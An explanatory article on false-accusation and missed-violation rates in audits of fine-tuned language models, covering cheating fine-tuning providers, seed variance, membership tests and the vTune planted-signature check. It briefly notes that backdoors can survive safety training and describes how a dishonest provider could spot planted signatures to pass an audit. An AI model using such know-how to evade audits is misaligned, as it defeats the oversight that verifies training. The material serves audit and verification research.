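# Type-1 and Type-2 error in audits of fine-tuned models when the results of honest training have no formula

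## What an audit of a fine-tuned model tests, and the two errors it can make

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model that has already gained general abilities from its first training, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It uses a much smaller set of examples, from a few dozen to tens of thousands, to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The aim is a model that does one job better or writes in a particular style. An audit of a fine-tuned model is a check on that extra training by someone who did not watch it happen. Because the evidence depends partly on chance, the auditor will sometimes reach the wrong verdict and either blame an honest trainer or clear a dishonest one.

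### Who trains, who audits, and with what access

Often the trainer is a company that sells training as a service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the usual arrangement. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with good answers, picks a base model and starts a job. OpenAI updates the weights on its own machines and sends back a model ID, which the customer uses to query the model. The job record also lists the number of passes through the data and the random seed, but OpenAI writes those entries itself.

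OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. New users can no longer join, and existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a customer quoted in the company forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Fine-tuning services are still available elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one in which customers write their own training code while the company's hardware does the computing, for models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights.

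The auditor may be the customer, a regulator or the developer's own staff. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. In one, a development team keeps fine-tuning a model that has passed its safety evaluations and wants to know about any drastic side effects. In the other, a regulator has certified a model and wants to know whether the public is still getting that model, but can check only by sending queries.

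An audit depends heavily on how much the auditor can see. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for three levels of access. A white-box auditor has the model's weights. A grey-box auditor gets the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, which only a fraction of public services reveal. A black-box auditor gets only the text that the model returns. Some auditors can also look at the training data. For example, the AI agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) has tools for reading samples of it and for querying the model.

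### What the auditor wants to know

An audit of a fine-tuned model tests whether the provider carried out the fine-tune that the customer ordered. A provider can save money by skipping some or all of the training, and a customer who can only query the model cannot easily tell. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) lists some cheap substitutes: the provider can return the base model unchanged, make small random changes to its weights, or train on only part of the data. In principle, a provider could prove the work cryptographically or do it inside secure hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing schemes of both kinds do not scale to modern language models, because the proofs take too much computation and the hardware has too little memory.

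An audit may test whether certain data went into the training. For example, a publisher may suspect that a model learned from its archive without a licence, or a hospital may have forbidden the use of some patient records. In these cases the auditor is often outside the deal between trainer and customer and has no order form for comparison. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that current release practices give only weak assurances about what data a trainer used.

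An audit can test whether the training added behaviour that nobody asked for. Someone may have added it on purpose, as with a backdoor, which stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. *PoTS* (2025) cites evidence that backdoors in language models can survive later safety training. Unrequested behaviour can also arise by accident. When Richter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on several clusters of ordinary language tasks, its average toxicity score went up. The most toxic model was trained on a mixture that included turning code into text and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a comparison model deliberately tuned to refuse less. A check for such broad drift is a poor way to find a backdoor, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge, because general prompts may never trigger it.

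### A test in numbers

Auditors rarely observe the answers to these questions directly, so they measure something that should differ between the innocent case and the guilty one.

Suppose a company orders a fine-tune on its product manuals. To check the work, it asks the returned model 100 questions whose answers are in the manuals and counts the correct replies. That count is the test statistic, the number that the auditor computes from the model and compares with a threshold. Suppose also that models trained as promised average 70 correct answers, and that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them score between 60 and 80. Providers who skip the work return various cheap substitutes, which average 40 with the same spread. The company sets its threshold at 50 and finds against the provider if the score is lower.

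In such a procedure, the null hypothesis is the claim that the tester assumes to be true until the evidence becomes too unlikely under it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the provider trained the model as promised. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the returned model scores 48, the p-value is 1.4%, because 1.4% of honestly trained models would score 48 or lower. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a limit called the significance level, which many people fix before the test, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Type I and II Errors and Significance Levels* explains. A threshold on the score is equivalent to a limit on the p-value. A threshold of 50 corresponds to a significance level of 2.3%, so the company rejects the null hypothesis at a p-value of 1.4%.

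A Type-1 error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. A Type-2 error is failing to reject it when it is false. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, which is one minus the Type-2 error rate.

| | Score below 50: the company rejects the null | Score of 50 or more: the company does not reject |
|---|---|---|
| Provider trained as promised (null true) | Type-1 error: 2.3% | Correct: 97.7% |
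| Provider skipped the work (null false) | Correct: 84.1% (the power) | Type-2 error: 15.9% |

Only the rows add up to 100%. The 2.3% is the share of honest providers that the test accuses, not the chance that an accused provider is innocent. If 1,000 providers took this test and 10 of them had cheated, the company would accuse about 8 cheats and 23 honest providers, so about three-quarters of the accused would be innocent.

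### The labels depend on the null hypothesis

Instead of presuming that the provider is honest, the company could take "the provider skipped the work" as its null hypothesis and ask for evidence strong enough to reject it. This swaps the error labels, so clearing a provider who cheated becomes the Type-1 error and failing to clear an honest one becomes the Type-2 error.

The choice can also change the verdict. Suppose the model scores 55, halfway between the two averages. About 6.7% of honest models score 55 or lower, and about 6.7% of the substitutes score 55 or higher, so at a significance level of 5% the company can reject neither hypothesis. The provider therefore passes if the company presumes honesty, but if the company demands proof that the provider did the work, this score doesn't supply it.

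Both conventions occur in published tests. vTune tests whether a provider trained on the customer's data, and its null hypothesis is in effect that the provider did not. Rejecting that hypothesis clears the provider. Zhang and colleagues note that a failure to reject it does not establish that the provider skipped the training. If a customer treats the failure to reject as proof of guilt and the provider was honest, that mistake is a Type-2 error.

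*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses honest runs to set the threshold for its test. The test checks which model a provider is serving and involves no fine-tuning. A customer pays for answers from a large open model, and the provider may secretly run a smaller one. With each answer, the provider must return a compressed record of the model's internal state. The customer feeds the record to a small network and measures how far the output lies from a label that depends on a secret withheld from the provider. A short distance indicates the right model. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances Sun and colleagues recorded when they ran the promised model, so about one honest query in twenty should fail. On fresh prompts, 3.0% to 4.4% of honest queries failed, depending on which of five large models the customer had ordered. Smaller substitutes passed less than 3% of the time.

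The verdict on the provider comes from a batch of queries, and the null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, so flagging an honest provider is a Type-1 error. For a single query, Sun and colleagues call the same mistake a "false negative", because a positive result in their scheme means that the right model answered. The mistake would have a third name in vTune.

(The batch figures deserve some caution as well. For 30 queries and a requirement that half of them pass, Sun and colleagues report a Type-1 error rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. They used a bell-curve approximation. The exact binomial formula with the same inputs gives roughly 10⁻¹⁶, and both calculations assume that the queries fail independently of one another. Either number is negligible in practice, but they differ by a factor with more than thirty zeros.)

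Colgate University's notes on significance tests call "Type I" and "Type II" "completely uninformative names". In audits the names are also misleading, because a reader who does not know the null hypothesis can get them backwards. Plainer names are *false accusation*, for a finding against a trainer who did nothing wrong, and *missed violation*, for a pass given to a trainer who broke the promise.

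| Test | Null hypothesis | A false accusation is a | A missed violation is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTune (Zhang and colleagues) | The provider did not train on the customer's data | Type-2 error | Type-1 error |
| SVIP (Sun and colleagues) | The provider is honest | Type-1 error | Type-2 error |
| Behaviour audit (Richter and colleagues) | Behaviour has changed by no more than a set tolerance | Type-1 error | Type-2 error |

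### Moving the threshold

The auditor cannot lower both error rates at once by moving the threshold. The chart shows the two bell curves from the invented example turned on their side. Each mark represents about 2% of the models.

```
Score     Work skipped         Trained as promised
10-20     x
20-30     xxxxxxx
30-40     xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
40-50     xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx    x
50-60     xxxxxxx              xxxxxxx
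60-70     x                    xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
70-80                          xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
80-90                          xxxxxxx
90-100                         x
```

The curves overlap between 40 and 70, so a score in that range could have come from either kind of provider. A threshold is a horizontal line across the chart, with lower scores above it. Honest models above the line are falsely accused, and substitutes below it are missed violations.

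| Threshold | False accusations | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 55 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 65 | 30.9% | 0.6% |

Which row is best depends on how much harm each mistake does. One aim, which Chauvin and colleagues adopt for detecting changes in a model, is to minimise the sum of the two error rates. In the example, that puts the threshold at 55. They also analyse an older rule from classical statistics, which is to cap the Type-1 error rate and then choose the test with the lowest Type-2 error rate within that cap. A company that will tolerate false accusations against only 1% of honest providers has to lower its threshold to about 47, and it then misses a quarter of the cheats. Only a better test statistic, which moves the curves further apart or makes them narrower, improves both rates together.

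The calculations above used both curves. If the company knows only how the substitutes score, it can still hold missed violations to 5% by setting the threshold a little above 56, but it can't tell what share of honest providers it will accuse. That share is about 9% if honest scores have a standard deviation of 10, as in the example, and about 25% if the standard deviation is 20. The company couldn't tell from its own procedure which of these rates applies. Knowing that honest models average 70 isn't enough, because the rate depends on the lower tail of the honest curve.

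Sun and colleagues could measure their honest curve because the promised model already existed as a fixed set of weights that anyone could download and run on as many prompts as they liked. A customer who orders a fine-tune has no such model to run, because the promised model does not exist until someone trains it. Even then, a second honest training may produce a model with a different score. The customer therefore needs another way to get the curve for honest training.

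## The honest-training distribution and why it has no formula

To find the curve for honest training, the customer first has to define what varies from one honest run to the next. The model f that comes out of a training run depends on four inputs:

```
f = Train(D, R, s, h)
```

D is the training data. R is the rest of the recipe: the base model, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of passes, and whether the trainer updates all the weights or only a small added set called an adapter. The random seed is s, and h is the hardware and software that do the arithmetic. The promise fixes D and R but leaves s and h open, so an honest trainer who repeated the job would get a slightly different model each time. Those models form the honest-training distribution. Computing the test statistic T on each of them gives a spread of numbers, and if S is the set of results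 that count against the trainer, then

```
false-accusation rate = Pr[ T(Train(D, R, s, h)) ∈ S ],   s and h drawn afresh
```

In the product-manual example, S was every score below 50. In an audit for undisclosed data, D is the training set without the disputed item. The missed-violation rate is the probability that the dishonest procedure produces a result outside S, so calculating it also requires an assumption about how the trainer cheated.

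### Where the randomness comes from

The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the model's parameters, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains. In fine-tuning, most of those starting values come from the base model, and only new weights, such as an adapter's, are set randomly.

Hardware matters because computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on a search system, reports four fine-tuning runs of one model with one recipe. Three of the runs shared a seed, but the runs also differed in graphics chips and in how the software split each batch of examples. The paper uses the spread across all four as its measure of run-to-run noise.

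Computing T can add its own noise. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes repeated trials on Amazon's Bedrock service with identical prompts and the temperature setting, which controls randomness in the output, at zero. The results still varied because of rounding and because the service sends requests to different machines. One changed word early in a long answer can alter everything after it.

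A customer who ordered the job knows D and usually most of R. The provider may report s, but it helps only if the customer can replay the whole job on matching hardware, and customers rarely learn h.

### A case with a formula

Suppose the model is a single number θ. It starts at 0, the customer's data have an average of 10, and each training step moves θ a tenth of the way towards that average, with some noise:

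```
θ_new = θ + 0.1 × (10 − θ) + 0.1 × ε
```

The noise ε represents the randomness in which examples come up. A new value is drawn at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The provider promises 20 steps. The test statistic is θ, and the customer finds against the provider if θ is below 6.5.

Each step multiplies the remaining distance to 10 by 0.9, and it shrinks the effect of all earlier noise by the same factor. After K steps,

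```
θ_K = 10 × (1 − 0.9^K) + 0.1 × (ε_K + 0.9 ε_(K−1) + … + 0.9^(K−1) ε_1)
```

A sum of independent bell-curve variables with fixed multipliers also follows a bell curve. Its mean here is 10 × (1 − 0.9^K) and its variance is 0.25 × (1 − 0.81^K) / 0.19. For an honest provider (K = 20), the mean is 8.78 and the standard deviation is 1.14. For a cheat who stops after 5 steps, the mean is 4.10 and the standard deviation is 0.93. The false-accusation rate is therefore 2.2% and the missed-violation rate is 0.5%. The customer can calculate both rates without training anything.

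There are published cases of the same kind. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) treats tests for whether a record was in the training data, known as membership tests. If the model's errors follow bell curves of known width for records inside and outside the training data, a formula gives the gap between the test's rates of correct and false detection. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, derived the curves for linear regression on bell-curve data with more parameters than data points. The model's prediction for a record has mean zero whether or not the record was in the training data, but its standard deviation is σ₁ if the record was in and σ₀ if it was not. When σ₁ is the larger, the best test finds that the record was in if the prediction is further from zero than a cut-off α. With Φ for the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value, the two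 error rates are

```
false detection  = 2 × (1 − Φ(α/σ₀))
missed detection = 2 × Φ(α/σ₁) − 1
```

Histograms from 20,000 simulated trainings matched the derived curves, but the formulas hold in the limit of infinitely many data points and parameters. Tan and colleagues also derived the distributions for finite sizes, which have no closed form even though the model is only a linear regression.

For a neural network, the derivation fails at the step where the constant 0.9 appears. Each training update is a nonlinear function of all the weights, so the effect of early noise on the final model depends on the path the weights take afterward, which depends on the later noise. The multipliers in the sum are therefore random, and the rule for adding bell curves no longer applies. The test statistic, such as a score on 100 written answers, is usually another nonlinear function of the weights.

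### The argument

The case for measuring the error rate instead of calculating it has four premises:

1. The false-accusation rate is a probability over training runs.
2. The test statistic is the end product of thousands of nonlinear updates, so its distribution has no exact formula.
3. The known approximations do not bound the probability of extreme results.
4. The auditor often lacks the recipe.

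If premises 1 to 3 hold, the auditor has to either train models to learn the rate or find a test whose error rate does not depend on training. If premise 4 also holds, the auditor may be unable to train models.

### How much honest runs differ

Premise 1 is true by definition, but it would matter little if honest runs were nearly identical, because the auditor could then train one honest model and treat its score as the honest score.

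Some evidence supports this. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model five times with the same recipe but a fresh sample of documents each time, then measured how often it preferred one Python construction to another. The results varied little between runs compared with the differences of 0.3 to 0.6 being studied. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports four repeats of both data generation and fine-tuning for three coding models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, with standard deviations between 0.33 and 1.49 percentage points. One of these models solved 47.8% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 23.4% without the training, so a check for whether it had been trained at all would hardly ever be wrong.

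Other fine-tunes vary far more. Dodge et al. (2020) and Mosbach et al. (2021) studied this sensitivity in BERT, an early language model. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the related model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another. They call this figure a variance, but their formula gives a standard deviation. The 18.22 came from a small task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy averaged 69.6%. Two of the five runs probably failed to learn, since three runs at about 84.5% and two at about 47% would give roughly that average and spread.

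Larger and newer models can fail in a similar way. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three adapter fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. Two had average scores near 76 and one fell to 68.7, which the paper attributes to an occasional failure rather than symmetric random variation. An auditor who had seen only the two good runs would have taken 68.7 as proof of cheating. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often the collapse happens, since one in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%. The language of the model's written reasoning did not change across the three runs, so the choice of test statistic matters a good deal.

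*InstructReplay* (2026) compares methods for teaching a model new facts. With three runs per method in each setting, the standard deviation of the main score ranged from 0.35 to 5.29 points.

The statistics that auditors use also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, five times per dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. An auditor who treated any share above 0.78 as a sign of tampering would flag the second model and clear the first, even though both came from honest training that differed only in the seed.

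*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports the AUC of a membership test on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on clinical notes. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random training record higher than a random unseen one. It was 0.884, 0.828 and 0.827 with three different seeds. The error bar on each figure was only about 0.002 because it covered the choice of evaluation records and not the training. All three models had trained on the records in question, so these figures are more relevant to how often the test misses a violation than to how often it flags an honestly trained model.

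Verdicts on single records are even less reliable. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that for many training records the probability of a correct "yes" was close to one half, with an average standard deviation of 0.143, so the answer could change with the random seed. The models were trained from scratch, which probably produces more variation than fine-tuning.

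So the objection holds when the violation is large and the statistic varies little between honest runs. If a provider skipped only a quarter of the data, or if the change in behaviour is subtle, honest runs can easily differ from each other by as much as the effect.

### Thousands of nonlinear updates

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) describe training as repeatedly applying the same noisy map to the weights. To see how errors spread, they made a tiny change to one of two copies of an image network, then trained both with identical noise. Early in training from scratch, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, with the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rising along the straight line between their final weights.

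Fine-tuning pretrained networks was orders of magnitude more stable in the same experiments, which is a fair objection to premise 2. But more pretraining did not always add stability. On two language tasks, the version of BERT with the most pretraining was the least stable, and Kwok and colleagues also found that longer pretraining could make the language model OLMo less stable when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The distance between copies also did not grow at the exponential rate that a linear system would predict. Greater stability narrows the honest-training distribution but does not give us a formula for it.

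*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) is a more direct challenge. It derives the trade-off between Type-1 and Type-2 errors for membership tests on models trained by ordinary gradient steps, without the need to train comparison models. For a single step, the distribution of the average over a batch of examples tends towards a bell curve, and the single-step results combine into a result for the whole run.

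This formula gives the lowest Type-2 error rate that any test could reach at a given Type-1 rate. An auditor cannot use it to find the Type-1 rate of a particular threshold on a particular statistic. Leemann and colleagues offer their own test with calculated error rates, but it uses the gradients from training, which a customer with a finished model does not have. Their null hypothesis also averages over fresh datasets from a population, whereas a customer's file is fixed.

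A formula is easier to derive when the trainer adds noise of known size at every step, as in the privacy method DP-SGD. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives a formula for the highest accuracy any membership test can reach. At one setting the limit was 55%, and the best possible test on a linear model reached 53.9%. But few customers order fine-tuning with that much noise, and the limit does not cover quiz scores.

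### Approximations and extreme results

An auditor could give up on an exact formula and look for a good approximation. The most promising one treats the fine-tuned model as the base model plus a straight-line correction:

```
f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (gradient of f₀ at x) · (change in weights)
```

With squared-error training, this makes every update linear in the weights, as in the single-number example, so the solution has a closed form. The idea is reasonable because fine-tuning often moves the weights only a little.

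In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the error of the linear approximation. The bound grows with training time. It assumes squared error, while language models normally train on a different loss. It also assumes a penalty of strength λ that pulls the weights back towards the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and as λ goes to zero, the bound grows with the square of training time. The bound covers the model's output on the training examples, while auditors usually want to know about other prompts. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also note that earlier experiments did not always find linear behaviour in fine-tuning.

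A valid bound must also be tight to be useful. If the approximate statistic is never off by more than δ, the chance that the true statistic falls below 6.5 is at most the chance that the approximate one falls below 6.5 + δ. In the single-number example, δ = 1 raises the guaranteed limit on the false-accusation rate from 2.2% to 13%, and δ = 2 raises it to 40%.

The other common shortcut is to assume that the noise in the updates follows a bell curve. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, found evidence against this in adapter fine-tuning of language models. The noise was heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values occurred far more often than a bell curve predicts, and it grew as the weights moved away from a reference point. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also reports heavy tails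 in the initial training of a small language model, with noise proportional to the size of the gradient. It is an open question whether AdamW, a standard training algorithm, can match the known guarantees of simpler methods under such noise (*Open Problem*, 2026).

The central limit theorem is not enough to show that the final weights follow a bell curve, even though they add up thousands of small updates. The theorem requires updates that have finite variance and depend little on one another. It also describes the middle of a distribution better than its edges, and an auditor who wants a false-accusation rate of 1% needs an accurate description of the edge.

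A bell curve sometimes fits well. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found that across training runs, the distribution of p, the probability an image classifier gives to the right answer, is far from a bell curve, but the distribution of log(p/(1 − p)) is close to one. They learned this by training many models, and still had to train models to find the mean and width for each image. An approximation can therefore reduce the number of runs an auditor needs, but the auditor still needs runs to show that it fits.

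### Derivable, samplable and unsamplable

How far premise 4 holds depends on who the auditor is. A customer who wrote the order knows much more than a publisher who suspects that a model learned from its archive. But even small gaps in knowledge can matter. If the honest provider in the single-number example had used a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the false-accusation rate would have risen from 2.2% to 54%.

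| Situation | What the auditor needs | Source of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable | A simple model, or known noise added in training, and the recipe | Calculation |
| Samplable | The data, the recipe and the means to train | Repeated training runs |
| Unsamplable | (data or recipe secret, or training too costly) | None, unless the auditor changes the test |

Most fine-tunes of open models fall in the middle row when the customer is the auditor. Carlini and colleagues faced the same situation with image models. They could not write down the distribution of models trained with or without a given picture, so they trained up to 256 models on random halves of the data and looked at the results. Each draw requires a full training run. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models, of 10 million to 1 billion weights, to study membership tests at scale. Few others do nearly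 as many runs. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

If the base model is closed, the customer can get more samples for estimating the honest-training distribution only by buying more jobs from the provider under suspicion. A provider that cheated on the first job may also cheat on the repeats, and the estimate would then be based on dishonest runs.

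Audits for undisclosed data in commercial models usually fall in the bottom row. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out why (this is a different group from the one behind vTune). They point out that even the null hypothesis "the model did not train on x" is vague, because it could cover every imaginable training set without x, including sets with near-copies of it. To make it precise, they imagine that the developer collected a dataset containing x and then tossed a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The dataset without x is D₀, and the false positive rate is

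```
FPR = Pr over f ~ Train(D₀) [ T(f, x) ∈ S | H₀ ]
```

where H₀ is the null hypothesis that the developer trained on D₀. This is the false-accusation rate from the start of the section, with D₀ as the data.

An outsider cannot estimate the honest-training distribution by sampling. The outsider doesn't know the rest of D₀, the developer usually keeps the training procedure secret, and retraining a large model costs too much even for someone who knows both. Repeating a fine-tune costs far less, but the secrecy remains. Testing the same model on other texts it cannot have seen is no substitute, because that gives a probability over texts for one model, and the formula requires a probability over models. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that if a data owner hides a randomly chosen string in the text before anyone collects it, the error rate can be calculated from that random choice.

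## vTune, a test with one error calculated and the other measured

The hidden random string that Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend to data owners can also help a customer who has ordered a fine-tune. In vTune, by Zhang and colleagues, the customer adds some odd examples to the training file and later checks whether the returned model learned them. The customer can try to calculate the chance that a model passes without training, because it depends on how they chose the string. The chance that an honestly trained model fails depends on what the model learned, so the vTune team had to train models to measure it.

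### How the customer plants the signature

Suppose the training file contains 10,000 recipes with their ingredient lists. The procedure has five steps:

1. The customer shows a few rows to a strong language model, such as GPT-4, and asks it to write a prompt that will produce unpredictable text on the same subject.
2. The customer gives that prompt to a second model, the generator, which writes two phrases: a trigger and a signature. The signature is about ten tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).
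3. The customer copies 50 examples from the file, adds the trigger to the end of each question and the signature to the start of each answer, and shuffles the copies into the file.
4. The provider trains on the whole file and returns the model.
5. The customer sends questions that end in the trigger and counts the answers that begin with the exact signature.

In one example, a question about the generic ingredients of strawberry freezer jam ends with the trigger "Intricate flavorfulness and nice textures are concerted". The trained model starts its answer with "To create this signature dessert combine rich oils" and then correctly lists berries, sugar and water.

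The provider passes if at least a share r of the N planted examples produce the signature. Zhang and colleagues set r at 10% and N at 0.5% of the dataset in their main experiments. N is higher for one set of chatbot conversations, where their table lists 470 planted examples among 15,000, or about 3%. They find that ten queries are enough in practice, and in a workshop abstract they put the cost of a test at $1 to $3 on popular fine-tuning services.

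A planted signature has a big advantage over an exam because an untrained model should almost never produce the signature. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models without planted examples and compared the results on ordinary tasks. Most scores barely changed, but Google's small Gemma 2B model answered 26.1% of 1,273 medical exam questions correctly without the planted examples and 32.9% with them. That gap is too large to come from the choice of questions. The 51 planted examples are unlikely to have taught the model medicine, so the likelier cause is variation between training runs. A customer who judged the provider by exam score would have to allow for differences of that size.

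### The calculated error

In vTune, a missed violation is the Type-1 error. To put a number on it, Zhang and colleagues imagine a well-informed cheat. This provider knows the generator, the prompt and the length of the signature, but not the signature itself. The best single guess is the phrase that the generator is most likely to write, known as the mode of its distribution. The formal null hypothesis is that the returned model always answers with the mode. If p is the mode's probability, the paper bounds the chance of passing with a binomial formula:

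```
Pr[pass] ≤ Pr[ X ≥ rN ],   X ~ Binomial(N, p)
```

The binomial distribution assumes independent trials, but these trials are dependent because all N planted examples share one signature. A cheat's guess at the signature matches on either every query or none, so the chance of passing is p, whatever the values of N and r.

The difference is large when p is not tiny. Suppose the most likely phrase has a probability of 1% and the customer requires five matches in ten. The formula gives a cheat about a 2 in 100 million chance of passing, but a cheat who repeats that phrase passes 1% of the time.

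A cheat could also give different guesses to different queries. Each answer can begin with only one phrase of the right length, and a guess is useful only if it appears in at least a share r of the answers, so at most 1/r guesses can be useful. The chance of passing is therefore at most p/r, or ten times p when r is 10%. This limit holds for any guessing strategy and does not assume independence.

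The p-values that the paper reports, which range from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵, are values of p, the probability of a single correct guess, rather than results of the binomial formula. This follows from the appendix, which says that p is often around 10⁻⁴⁰ and cites the table of p-values as support. For the recipes, the table gives 1.85 × 10⁻⁴⁵, while the binomial formula with 50 planted examples and five required matches would give about 5 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The appendix also says that requiring more matches lowers the chance of passing only if the queries are "not fully dependent". Zhang and colleagues therefore reported the right kind of number for a cheat who repeats one guess, although the main text's formula is wrong for that cheat.

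Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated p, the probability of the generator's most likely ten-token phrase. Nobody can search all possible phrases, so they drew 1,600 from the generator for each dataset and took the highest probability among them. That value can't be higher than p, but it can be lower if the sample missed the most likely phrase. They call the result an upper bound in places, but they also list an exact upper bound as future work.

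The shortfall can be enormous, because the most likely phrase is usually very different from a typical sample. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general property of distributions with many dimensions. Suppose a generator writes ten-word signatures, and at each position picks one favourite word with probability 20% and each of 800 other words with probability 0.1%. The most likely signature is ten favourites, with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Among 1,600 samples, the most probable one usually contains seven favourites and has probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 8 million.

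The published figures show signs of something similar. Zhang and colleagues give a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a signature of ten tokens as typical values. If a generator chose every token uniformly at random from that vocabulary, each signature would have a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The highest probability they found for the recipes is only about twice that, yet their signatures read like slightly strange English, which is far more predictable than random tokens. Either the signatures were longer, or the generator was sampling almost at random from a much larger vocabulary, or the estimate is much too low. The appendix also gives the order of magnitude as e⁻⁴⁰ in one sentence and 10⁻⁴⁰ in the next. e⁻⁴⁰ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, or roughly 2% per token, which is more plausible for readable text.

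The 1,600 samples do support a weaker claim. If the mode had a probability above 0.19%, there would have been a more than 95% chance that at least one sample was the mode, which would have made the estimate exact. The estimates are far lower, so the customer can be fairly confident that p is below 0.19% and that a cheat who varies the guesses passes less than 1.9% of the time at r = 10%. This bound is more than forty orders of magnitude weaker than the published p-value for the recipes, but it is good enough for many customers.

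A better search, such as beam search, would help. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this method, which builds many phrases in parallel, one token at a time, and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. In the invented example, it would find the ten favourites immediately. But in a real model, any phrase it finds may still be less likely than the mode, so the result is again a lower bound on p.

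The customer can get a true upper bound by having the generator add tokens until the probability of the whole phrase falls below one in a trillion. Every possible signature, including the mode, then has a probability below that threshold. (If the cheat knows the length, the bound has to be multiplied by the number of possible lengths, which hardly matters.) vTune's generator similarly adds tokens until the signature reaches a minimum "entropy". An exact bound already follows from that minimum if "entropy" means the improbability of the whole phrase, but not if it means the average unpredictability of the next token.

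A bigger threat to the calculation is that the provider may not need to guess the signature, because it is in the training file, at the start of 50 answers. A provider who finds it could train on those 50 examples alone and pass. Zhang and colleagues consider two ways to look for it, asking a language model to pick out the odd examples and searching for repeated phrases, and they report that vTune withstood the attacks they tried. Ordinary files also contain repeated phrases, such as stock openings for maths answers, which makes the signature somewhat harder to spot. But no formula gives the chance that a determined provider will find it, and a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁵ does not account for that risk.

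Most dishonest providers probably make less effort than this. For a provider who returns the base model unchanged, Zhang and colleagues computed the probability of the signature under each base model they tested. It was zero to machine precision for all seven datasets.

### The measured error

The Type-2 error here is a false accusation. It happens when an honestly trained model does not learn the signature and the customer treats the failed test as proof of cheating, despite the paper's warning not to.

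Zhang and colleagues measured how often honest training plants the signature by training two small models, Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 2 7B, on seven datasets using adapters. The activation rate is the share of planted examples for which the trained model produces the signature.

| Dataset | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| RecipeNLG (recipes) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MathInstruct (maths problems) | 0.93 | 0.98 |
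| ShareGPT (chatbot conversations) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| XLSum (summaries of Japanese news) | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CodeFeedback (programming tasks) | 0.92 | 0.60 |

All 14 runs pass at r = 10%. The lowest rate, 0.36, comes from the only dataset that is not in English, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the language is the reason.

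These rates come from models that had made five passes through the data. The appendix gives the rates after each pass, which show how much an honest provider's audit result depends on the training recipe. After one pass, five of the 14 models never produced the signature. The next table applies two values of r to the published rates.

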